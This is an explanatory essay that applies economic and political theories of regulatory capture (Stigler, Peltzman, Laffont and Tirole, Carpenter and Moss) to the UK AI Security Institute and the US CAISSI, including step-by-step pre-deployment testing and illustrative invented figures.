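# Theories of regulatory capture applied to government AI testing bodies

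## What government AI testing bodies do and what they need from developers

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts from serving the public interest to serving the industry it covers. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying agencies that set railway rates, issue licences or enforce safety rules, and they still disagree about how capture happens. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire the rules they want by giving politicians votes and money in return. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian, argue that capture comes in degrees and that people allege it more often than they prove it. The legal scholar James Kwak has described cultural capture, in which regulators move toward an industry's view because they identify with its people or admire them.

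Since 2023 governments have been setting up AI testing bodies, a new kind of public organisation that raises the same worry. These bodies evaluate advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards, usually without any power to license or ban them. Two prominent ones are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries. Testing bodies study the work of developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also rely on these companies for much of what they need to evaluate the models.

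### What there is to capture

A regulator, in the usual sense, is a public body with legal power to make or enforce rules for an industry. It can refuse a licence, fix a price or impose a fine, so companies have reason to want it on their side. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has this power. If UK AISI's scientists find that a model helps people break into computer systems, they can tell the developer and ministers, but the developer decides whether to release the model. This raises the question of whether either body has any power for an industry to capture.

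The findings of government AI testing bodies matter because politicians act on them, though this influence is less tangible than the power to grant a licence. In late November 2026, UK AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof the methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham called for an international agreement on AI the day the letter came out. It is hard to say how much the institute influenced him, since the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also credits his conversations with the heads of AI companies.

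A developer with a worrying test result may only want to keep it quiet. A testing body can easily withhold a result, and outsiders cannot tell an unpublished finding from a test that never took place. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that critics of CAISSI, which has stopped publishing its research on models, fear that somebody could alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry.

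Testing can also give developers a form of endorsement. A company can offer customers and lawmakers some reassurance by telling them that government scientists examined its model, even if the scientists had little time or found problems. ABC News notes that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company might make that request because it wants competent examiners or because it values the endorsement, and the request alone does not show which.

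Developers may gain most from influencing later rules. UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and CAISI's staff help industry write voluntary standards. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government would consider compulsory testing before release if it seemed necessary, according to IT Pro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation*. Anyone drafting such a law would probably start from existing tests, so a gap in those tests that suits developers today could become part of the law.

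A testing body can be worth capturing without being captured. Carpenter and Moss define capture as the consistent direction of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, by that industry's intent and action. A testing body that fails the public only because it is short of money, or because a government has silenced it for its own reasons, is not captured under this definition. The "public interest" is hard to define, and people disagree about how much risk from AI is acceptable. For a body that only tests and advises, a modest standard is enough. Ministers and the public should get an accurate account of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, whether or not the developer likes the findings.

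### UK AISI and CAISSI in late 2026

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that "Security" better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the Burnham government has since decided to disband, Computer Weekly reported. The Cabinet Office now issues some of the main announcements about the institute, but at the end of November 2026 the institute's website still listed the old department as its home.

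UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. Ministers have presented this as a strength. One told Parliament that developers respect the institute, adding, "That is why it has early access" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Narayan's remark about compulsory testing in the summer of 2026 departs from that answer but has not yet become policy.

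The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its researchers measure how much a model helps with cyber-attacks and how well the model's safeguards prevent misuse. They also study whether models behave as their makers intend (alignment) and whether people could keep control of a model that did not. Other work examines whether a model could copy itself or do AI research alone, and how models influence people's views.

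The American body also dates from 2023. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to the wiki EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It had been renamed again by October 2026, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general.

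CAISSI has no power to compel developers either. Its remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign rivals' models. The same remit makes CAISSI the industry's main point of contact in the US government and tasks it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. An agency that both tests developers' models and protects their interests abroad has some reason to see them as clients, whether or not they try to influence it.

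The Associated Press story puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The official figures roughly support this. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from a group of House members, gives the same $10 million, out of $55 million that Congress set aside for NIST's AI research and measurement. The $10 million is a ceiling, because Congress agreed to "up to $10,000,000", as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026. At that rate, the British body's £66 million is about $89 million, which makes CAISSI's budget closer to one-ninth of it than one-eighth.

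The funding gap is about to widen. The £120 million in that conversion is new money for UK AISI, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced without specifying a period. If spread over four years, it would bring the institute's funding to £96 million a year, almost thirteen times CAISSI's ceiling. The two figures are not fully comparable, because UK AISI also runs a broad research programme and CAISSI can work with colleagues elsewhere in NIST, but adjusting for these differences is unlikely to close the gap.

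### One evaluation, step by step

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. The UK and US institutes did their first joint evaluation on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is a closed model, which means that the developer keeps the trained model on its own machines and outsiders can only send it requests.

1. The testing body and the developer reach an agreement. The developer has to be willing, and it can be willing for one model and not for the next. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit a model to UK AISI for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

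2. The developer opens a connection to the unreleased model. Because it picks both this date and the launch date, it also settles how long the testers have.

3. The testers choose what to look for. They cannot test everything in the time, so they pick a few threats and decide what result would count as alarming. The developer has watched the model through training and knows where it improved most. Testers without that knowledge may spend their days on the wrong abilities.

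4. The testers ask for a second version of the model, one without safeguards. The version meant for the public refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal shows that the safeguard held on that attempt. It does not show what the model could do for somebody who got past the safeguard. To judge the safeguards the testers need the public version, and to judge the underlying ability they need one that does not refuse. Only the developer can readily supply it.

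5. The testers run the tests. In a cyber test they might give the model some software tools and a practice network to break into, and let it work for hours. UK AISI has its own testing software, called Inspect, and its own computing for the practice network. The closed model still runs on the developer's machines, so the testers need a generous allowance of use. They may need technical help as well. When a model does badly, either it lacks the ability or the testers have set it up wrongly, and the developer's engineers are the people best placed to know which.

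6. The testers interpret the results and tell the developer, which can correct mistakes and repair weak safeguards before launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI's pre-deployment evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The decision to release stays with the company.

7. The testing body publishes a report, or part of one, or nothing. Results on an unreleased model contain confidential information about a product and sometimes hints for misusing it, so in practice the testers need the developer's consent to print them. A company protecting a real trade secret and a company hiding an embarrassing result can give the same reason for saying no.

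### Access, expertise and framing of risk

Most of what the testers need in these steps is access to the model, to a version without safeguards, and to a computing allowance. They may also need the developer's consent to publish, which a developer can make a condition of any of this access. Testers can't buy an unreleased AI model, whereas the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, can buy a car from a dealer. The European Union has legal powers over developers that the UK and the US lack, but UK AISI needs the developers' goodwill and, as became clear in 2026, the US government's. The Trump administration had asked American companies not to share new models with the institute before release and then dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October the Cabinet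 Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models.

Testing bodies do not depend on developers for all access, because some developers publish their trained models for anyone to download. CAISI has assessed two of these open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both Chinese, without needing permission. Researchers at the AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks the same two models perform about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. A testing body that lost all its agreements with developers could therefore still learn roughly what closed models could do some months earlier, but it could not warn of new capabilities before release, which is the purpose of pre-release testing.

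The dependence on expertise starts with an information asymmetry, in which one party knows much more than the other. Every regulator faces one, and in AI it is large because a few companies, which pay better than governments do, hold much of the knowledge about how to build and test the strongest models. UK AISI has responded by hiring experts. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, was its chief technology officer until the end of September 2026 and then became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). CAISSI has also looked for outside experts through federal hiring, guest researchers and work with non-profits (NIST, *Express Interest in Working With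 CAISI*).

Money from developers matters less, since taxpayers provide the core funding for both bodies. Developers do contribute outside that core. For example, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that UK AISI runs, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Testing bodies also depend on developers to frame risk, and this is the hardest of the three dependencies to see. Someone has to decide which dangers to test for, how to measure them and how bad a result must be to cause concern, and developers were working on these questions before governments had testers. The answers are not obvious, and UK AISI and CAISSI differ in emphasis even though they test some of the same models. UK AISI studies whether people could lose control of a model, while CAISSI's remit focuses on demonstrable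 risks. CAISSI is also drafting guidance on how to measure "uplift", the extra help AI gives a person with a harmful task. NIST is taking public comments on the draft until February 2027, and developers will have more data to put in their comments than almost anyone else. Open-weight models don't remove this dependence, because a tester can download GLM-5.2 without asking anyone and still check it only for the dangers that the industry has taught people to look for.

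## Economic capture: Stigler's theory and the models that followed

Testing bodies depend on developers for access and knowledge. George Stigler's theory of capture is instead about politicians, who need votes and money, both of which an organised industry can supply.

Before Stigler, most economists believed that government regulates because the public demands a remedy for inefficient or unfair markets. Posner, in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, later called this the "public interest" theory. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He admitted exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, and thought the same theory could explain them. The economist Sam Peltzman, in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989), gives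 the theory's founding assumption that politicians pursue their own interests like everybody else, so groups can influence them with financial or other support. Economic capture is capture that works in this way, through votes, money, jobs or threats.

### What an industry wants from the state

The state has the power to coerce, which no company has. Stigler listed four ways an industry might want the state to use that power.

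The most obvious way for a government to help an industry is to give it money. American airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies up to 1968, whether or not they carried mail. But a subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it. Stigler argued that this was why US oil refiners of his day preferred import quotas to cash, which they would have had to share with every new refiner. The quotas cost the public $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much.

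An industry would therefore rather control who may enter it, and Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek this control. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in the late 1960s, while freight grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications for new licences came in each year. Entry-barrier capture occurs when an industry obtains rules that protect established firms from new competitors.

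Industries also want influence over substitutes, which compete with their products, and complements, which sell alongside them. Butter producers would like the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Finally, an industry may want the government to fix prices, because firms that have kept newcomers out can still undercut each other. Stigler's example was the ban on paying interest on current accounts, which saved banks from competing for most ordinary depositors.

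Regulation also has drawbacks for the industry it benefits. Small firms get more than their market share of the benefits. The smallest oil refiners, for example, received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, while the largest received 3.8%. Official procedures cause delay and expense. Outsiders also get a say in the industry's decisions, which is why railways had such trouble closing lines that lost money.

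### Why small groups beat large ones

Stigler held that an industry gains less from regulatory favours than the rest of society loses. In a democracy the losers have far more votes, so he needed to explain why they don't block these favours.

Stigler's answer begins with the effort of paying attention. The oil quotas cost some 200 million Americans $5 billion a year, or about $25 each. To get that $25 back, a voter would have had to learn how the quotas worked, find out where each candidate stood, and then vote for somebody who also held views on schools, taxes and war. Hardly anyone would go to that trouble for $25, but a refiner with millions at stake would.

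A group has to know its interest and also act on it. Anybody who benefits from a campaign can leave the work to others, which economists call free riding, and this usually gets worse as the group grows. The economist Mancur Olson described this collective action problem in 1965. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it favours a concentrated industry over a scattered public.

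The industry then has to give a political party the votes and resources it needs. The party needs them constantly, since an election is only the last step in winning support. Companies can give to campaigns, raise funds, employ party workers and persuade their own staff to vote for the party. Stigler suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because anyone can hire a congressman's law firm, whereas a congressman who was a doctor would have to be bribed. A politician who turned down ten large industries would face ten well-funded efforts to replace him, and the voters he had protected would barely have noticed what he did for them.

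Stigler thought that being small helps an industry only up to a point, because the smallest industries could not afford to take part in politics unless they had some special advantage, such as dominating a thinly populated district. He also suggested that more concentrated industries can invest more in getting the laws they want, though he called this only a plausible conjecture.

### Truck weights and occupational licences

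Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of state law. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways, mainly on short journeys. If interest groups shaped these limits, states where many farmers owned trucks should have allowed heavier ones, because farmers were a powerful lobby. States where railways carried goods over long distances should also have allowed heavier trucks, because trucks threatened those railways less. Stigler also included the quality of state highways, since the public would worry about heavy trucks damaging poor roads.

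Stigler used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how the weight limit varied with each factor when the other two stayed the same. Most states set the limit for four-wheel trucks between 18,000 and 30,000 pounds. His estimates, restated for round-number changes in each factor, are as follows.

| Difference between states | Change in four-wheel limit | Change in six-wheel limit |
|---|---|---|
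| 100 more farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers | +3,360 lb | +4,370 lb |
| Average rail haul 100 miles longer | +2,870 lb | +7,880 lb |
| 10 percentage points more high-quality highway | +2,640 lb | +2,530 lb |
| Share of variation that the three factors explain | 50% | 24% |

Every estimate is in the direction Stigler predicted. He described all three factors as statistically significant, but for six-wheel trucks the estimate for road quality is only 1.15 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

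The second test concerned occupational licensing, which restricts entry to a trade. For each of 11 occupations, Stigler looked at when each state first required a licence. He expected earlier licensing where the occupation had more votes because it made up more of the workforce, and where more of its members lived in big cities and could organise more easily. He wrote that the results were "not robust". Of the 22 estimates, nine were statistically significant, all in the expected direction. The other 13 were not significant, and some went in the opposite direction. The two factors explained a third of the variation in licensing dates for veterinarians and less than 1% for embalmers.

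Stigler got somewhat clearer results by comparing occupations. In 1960 the licensed professions in his sample had an average income of $8,741, and the unlicensed ones $5,768. Licensed professionals were also less likely to work for businesses, which would have had a reason to resist paying them more. Veterinarians were the only group in the licensing test with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed them later. Opposition from these organised customers seems to have delayed licensing.

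These patterns also fit the public interest theory fairly well. Carrigan and Coglianese, drawing on work by Daniel Carpenter, point out that rail hauls may be longest in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. States may likewise have first licensed the occupations whose customers most needed protection. Stigler's best evidence is probably a rule he mentions in passing. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. A truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so the rule is hard to explain except as protection for railways.

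### Peltzman's politician

In Stigler's account, politics resembles an auction with one winner. Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) showed why even the winner gets less than it wants. Peltzman reported that Stigler had reached the same conclusion at the same time.

Peltzman modeled a politician who sets the price of a product to win as much support as possible. That support is M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit. Consumers dislike high prices, so M_p < 0, where M_p is the change in support from a slightly higher price with profit held fixed. The industry rewards the politician for profit, so M_π > 0.

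The politician can't choose price and profit separately, because profit depends on the price and on the cost of production, c:

π = f(p, c)

The term f_p is the extra profit from a slightly higher price. It is positive at low prices and shrinks to zero at the monopoly price, where profit peaks. Above that price, further increases drive away so many customers that profit falls.

Now suppose the politician raises the price a little. Consumers withdraw some support, which is the M_p part. The industry earns f_p more and repays each unit of profit with M_π of support. The politician should keep going until the gain and the loss cancel out:

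M_p + M_π f_p = 0, and therefore f_p = −M_p / M_π

Since M_p is negative and M_π is positive, the right-hand side is positive. Profit is therefore still rising with price at the price the politician picks, so that price is below the monopoly price.

At the monopoly price, a tiny price cut costs the industry almost nothing, because profit barely changes near its maximum, but it wins over some consumers. A politician who wants support will therefore always make that first cut. Each further cut costs the industry more, and the politician stops when the next one would lose as much support from the industry as it would win from consumers. The industry would keep the full monopoly price only if the price had no effect on consumers' support.

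Peltzman tested the idea on air fares. Long flights cost less per mile than short ones, and he expected a politically minded regulator to spread some of that saving over all passengers, so the ratio of fare to cost would keep rising with distance. An airline interested only in profit would stop raising the ratio at about 600 miles, because hardly anyone would go farther than that by car or train. In data on 29 routes from 1968, the ratio kept rising beyond 600 miles, as he had predicted. The pattern had disappeared by 1974 because the Civil Aeronautics Board had started to base fares on costs. Peltzman admitted his model could not explain the change.

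The theory faced a bigger problem when the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Carrigan and Coglianese call this hard to square with Stigler's emphasis on barriers to entry. Trucking companies had successfully defended their protection from competition in 1971, when Peltzman worked for President Nixon's economic advisers. In an essay for Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, he recalls that Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, killed a plan for more competition because truckers and their union had frightened so many members of Congress. Ford revived the idea as president in 1975, by which time inflation had made falling prices politically valuable. Peltzman later worked out that, in his theory's terms, political support had come to depend more on price.

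### A supervisor who can hide what it finds

Carrigan and Coglianese also criticise Stigler for hardly distinguishing legislators from the officials who work for them. The distinction matters for a testing body, which can only investigate and report its findings.

Laffont and Tirole (1988) modeled that situation in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. They published the paper in a journal in 1991 under the same title and with the same main results.

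The model has three players. A firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run. Congress pays the firm to produce something and wants to pay no more than necessary, but it can't see which technology the firm has. An agency investigates for Congress and learns either the truth or nothing, with odds that depend on its budget. If the agency learns the truth, it can prove it or pretend to have found nothing, but it can't invent a finding.

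A firm with cheap technology has something to hide. While Congress thinks the technology might be expensive, it has to offer enough to keep an expensive firm in business, and a cheap firm can take the same payment and do less work for it. Laffont and Tirole call this gain an informational rent. In their notation it is

Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)

Here e is the cost-cutting effort that Congress wants from an expensive firm, ψ(e) is what that effort costs the managers, and Δβ is the difference in cost between the two technologies. A cheap firm can pass for an expensive one with less effort, e − Δβ, and what its managers save is their rent. If the agency proves that the technology is cheap, Congress cuts the payment and the rent disappears. The rent is therefore the most that the firm would pay for silence. A firm whose technology is expensive has no rent to lose, so it won't pay anything.

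A firm can reward an agency without bribing it. Laffont and Tirole list future jobs, friendly personal relations, an industry's restraint in criticising the agency in public, and campaign money for politicians who have influence over it. All of these are inefficient, so the firm has to spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency a benefit worth $1, where λ covers the waste, the legal risk and the official's reluctance to betray the public.

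Suppose Congress rewards the agency with s₁ for proving that the technology is cheap and s₀ for reporting nothing. To buy silence, the firm has to replace the difference. Honest reporting pays when that would cost the firm at least as much as the secret is worth:

(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ(e)

Congress can meet this condition by paying more for reports that hurt the firm, but that takes public money. It can also reduce the right-hand side by leaving the firm less rent to protect. In the model, it does this by asking a high-cost firm for less effort, e, and covering more of its costs. This works because the rent grows with e, but it also gives a high-cost firm less reason to become efficient.

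In this solution nobody pays a bribe, because Congress has designed the contracts so that bribery isn't worthwhile. Capture still harms the public, because those contracts are weaker. An investigator who looked only for corrupt officials would find none and might conclude that capture had done no harm.

Laffont and Tirole also found that a group's power depends on whether it wants information hidden or revealed. The agency's only discretion is to conceal, so only a group that gains from concealment has a reason to pay it. Such groups can include opponents of the industry. In one version of the model, residents suffer from a factory's pollution, and Congress orders less production when it lacks the agency's information. The residents and the factory then both benefit if the agency keeps quiet, so organised critics of an industry don't automatically cancel out its influence.

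The model fits AI testing quite closely, with a developer as the firm, a testing body as the agency, and ministers or Congress as the people who need to know. The hidden fact is what an AI model can do, or how badly its safeguards work. The fit is weakest on proof, because testers have to judge what a low score means, and an official can soften that judgement without hiding any document. Laffont and Tirole also assume that Congress wants what is best for society, which they admit is an oversimplification.

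### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are made up. Suppose testers find, just before a new model's launch, that it gives serious help with cyber-attacks. If ministers read the report as written, they will press the developer to wait, which will delay the release by 60 days at a cost of £40 million. If the official in charge changes the finding to "inconclusive", the launch will go ahead on schedule.

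The developer can't hand the official money directly. It can hint at a good job in a year or two, but it would then have to pay for a post it may not need and risk exposure. Suppose that every £1 of benefit to the official therefore costs the developer £20, and that the honest report is worth £100,000 more to the official than the inconclusive one, in promotion and reputation. The developer can match that by spending £2 million, and it saves £40 million if it does, so the condition for honest reporting fails by a wide margin.

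There are several ways to repair it:

- Raise the official's reward for honesty from £100,000 to £2 million, which no civil service would do.
- Make favours harder to deliver, for instance by restricting later jobs in the industry. On its own this would have to raise the cost of each £1 of benefit from £20 to £400.
- Reduce what the developer stands to lose. If testing starts earlier, the developer can fix most problems before the launch date. A delay of three days costs £2 million, and at that point buying the official is no longer worth it.
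- Add a second tester. If another institute has a 95% chance of finding and reporting the same problem, a softened report saves the developer only £2 million on average.

The effects of modest changes also multiply. If favours cost twice as much to deliver and honesty brings twice the reward, the developer has to spend £8 million, and a delay of up to 12 days is safe.

A threat can affect the same calculation. If testers would lose access to the next model by reporting honestly, the reward for honesty is smaller, even if the developer spends nothing.

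The example assumes that ministers can cause a delay. If they can't, the developer can ignore the report and has less reason to corrupt the testers. In this way, weak powers help protect the testers' honesty, but they also limit what an honest report can achieve. An agency that can't afford to investigate has no findings to hide, so a developer that prefers ignorance might do better to oppose the agency's funding than to court its staff.

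### Whether winning proves buying

Critics have long complained that the economic theory can become circular. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so if a researcher takes the benefit as proof of influence, the theory will look right whichever rule is adopted.

In 1975 Stigler wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects" of a policy. Carpenter, in his essay for Lancieri and colleagues, calls this principle logically incorrect and offers a counterexample in which a regulator approves new products and learns honestly from experience. The regulator has seen many products from older firms and few from newcomers, so it has fewer doubts about the older firms and tends to decide in their favour, giving them an advantage they never asked for. Carpenter reports that this model fits the behaviour of the Food and Drug Administration, the American medicines regulator,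 far better than Stigler's does. An AI testing body could behave the same way. If it has examined five models from one developer, it will probably be more confident about the sixth than about a start-up's first.

Industries also fight rules that should benefit them. According to Carpenter, the established drug companies that stood to gain most from the American medicines laws of 1938 and 1962 opposed both "tooth and nail". Some bad policies also have causes unrelated to industry. The economist Andrei Shleifer, writing in the same collection, blames many of them on ideology, ignorance and agencies with too narrow a mission.

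Stigler answered the charge of circularity in the same 1975 passage. He wrote that the theory would be wrong if a group with more to gain and lower costs of political action lost to a group with less to gain and higher costs. A researcher can test this by measuring the groups' stakes and organisation first, then seeing who wins. Stigler did this in the truck study, where he counted farm trucks and measured rail hauls without using the weight limits.

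The reply answers the charge that nothing could refute the theory, but it is less effective against Carpenter's account of an honest regulator, because both accounts predict that established firms will do well. To tell them apart, a researcher needs evidence of what the industry did, and Carpenter and Moss have since proposed a three-part standard of proof. The public interest theory should be tested just as strictly. According to a 2011 outline of Roger Noll's *Economic Perspectives on the Politics of Regulation*, that theory assumes that governments regulate only where a market has failed, choose the best tool, and stop once the costs exceed the benefits. Few long-lived regulations would meet all three conditions, though a bad rule can survive through inertia as easily as through lobbying.

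### What the theory predicts for a body that only tests

A testing body can't offer most of what industries wanted from regulation in Stigler's theory. Governments also set up these bodies for their own reasons, and the theory explains poorly how regulation begins. Peltzman concedes in his later essay that industries often resist new regulation and gain influence only once it exists. The theory is therefore most useful for predicting what developers will want from testing now that it has started.

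Economic theories of capture predict that companies will support regulation that burdens their rivals. Lancieri and Zingales mention that Hewlett Packard pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its competitors' costs. AI tests could work similarly if customers or governments began to require them. Preparing a model for testing takes staff and time, and a large company can spread that expense over far more sales than a small one can. Companies with closed models also compete with open-weight models, which are substitutes in Stigler's sense. These companies would gain from tests that focus on the dangers of letting anyone download a model, whether or not those are the greatest dangers.

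Stigler's theory also implies that developers will want the endorsement. A free examination by government scientists is a kind of subsidy. Stigler's objection to cash subsidies was that newcomers would share them, but newcomers can't share this one until the testers have time for them. A developer would benefit most from a body that tests few companies, announces each test and says little about the results. The theory therefore predicts that developers will favor larger testing budgets more strongly than compulsory publication of results.

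Testing may also displace stricter rules. In Peltzman's model, politicians have to give worried voters something, and a test that can't stop a release is probably the concession that burdens developers least. If developers support voluntary testing for this reason, their support should grow when licensing or legal liability looks likely and fade when that threat passes. A developer that wanted testing for its own sake would support it whether or not stricter rules looked likely. The theory would have difficulty explaining a developer that campaigned for a power to delay its own models when no rival would be worse affected.

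AI developers have to contend with other organised interests, as veterinarians did with livestock farmers. Banks and other large companies would lose money in a wave of cyber-attacks, and they are few, rich and well informed. Nobody with comparable resources has a special stake in whether AI models manipulate the public or escape human control, because those harms would fall on everyone. If Stigler was right that small groups organise more easily than large ones, developers will find it harder to soften tests for cyber-attacks than tests for manipulation or loss of control.

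## Weak and strong capture: Carpenter and Moss's theory of degrees

Stigler's theory explains why an industry would want influence over a public body, but it is less useful for judging how much harm that influence does. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection of essays they edited, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that people diagnose capture too readily and then prescribe too drastic a cure, usually deregulation. They think capture comes in degrees. A regulator can give way to industry on some points and still leave the public better off than it would be with no regulation.

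### Why people over-diagnose capture

During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Carpenter and Moss noticed dozens, perhaps hundreds, of claims that industries had captured their regulators. The claims fitted the events, but few came with solid evidence. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The argument would be a good reason to question the son, but not enough to convict him.

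In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied "the popular clamor" for supervision that was "almost entirely nominal", and he expected it to take the railroads' view as it got older. The letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted capture, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that capture happened.

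Another supposed classic case of capture is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. Later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep out rivals. Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the historical record for the 2014 collection. Wallach recounts in his review, *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, that they found engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs didn't want to lose frequencies. Broadcasters were divided, and some were expansion's strongest supporters. In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter put the evidence for capture in this case at "essentially zero".

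The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, is a harder case. Some of its officials took bribes and lavish gifts from oil companies. But Christopher Carrigan finds in his essay in the collection that voters and elected politicians also wanted more drilling, so the agency might have favoured production even if all its staff had been honest.

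### The definition and its parts

Carpenter and Moss define capture as a consistent shift in regulation from the public interest toward the industry's, which the industry intends and brings about. The shift can occur in how rules are written or how they are applied. A single lapse doesn't count as capture. The definition doesn't depend on the method, so bribes, threats and friendship can all lead to capture.

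To apply the definition, a researcher has to describe what regulation in the public interest would look like. Some people would look to the repeated choices of democratic majorities, and others would add up costs and benefits. Carpenter and Moss don't choose between these approaches, but they ask for a "defeasible" account, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong. For example, "Testers should tell ministers about every serious weakness they find" is open to challenge, and an investigator could check whether testers did it, whereas "Testers should protect the public" is too vague.

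The definition also requires intent by the industry. Companies can benefit from a regulator's mistake, a coincidence, an agency's gradual drift from its purpose, or a rule that is good for everybody. None of these is capture unless companies knowingly pushed regulation away from the public interest. The official doesn't need to share that intent. A tester who sincerely believes a developer's misleading account of a risk could be captured without knowing it, if the developer meant to mislead.

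Carpenter and Moss use "regulated industry" as shorthand for any group that could turn regulation to its own benefit, including a trade union or a group of activists. By the same reasoning, campaigners who got testers to exaggerate a danger could have captured them.

### Weak and strong capture

Capture is weak when industry influence reduces the public benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. Strong capture does so much harm that the public would be better off without the regulation or with a complete replacement.

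Moss and Carpenter put this into a simple formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes. The regulation is worth having, without capture, if

B − K ≥ η

where η is the lowest net benefit at which people should prefer the regulation to the alternative. Capture is strong if it reverses that result:

B − K − C < η

It follows that capture becomes strong once C is greater than B − K − η.

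Suppose a testing body costs £50 million a year, and we compare it with a world where nobody tests AI models, so η is zero. All the figures are invented.

| | No influence | Weak capture | Strong capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | £250 million | £130 million | £30 million |
| Running cost | £50 million | £50 million | £50 million |
| Net public benefit | £200 million | £80 million | −£20 million |

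With weak capture, the public loses £120 million a year to industry influence but would lose another £80 million if the government closed the body. With strong capture, closing the body would save the public £20 million.

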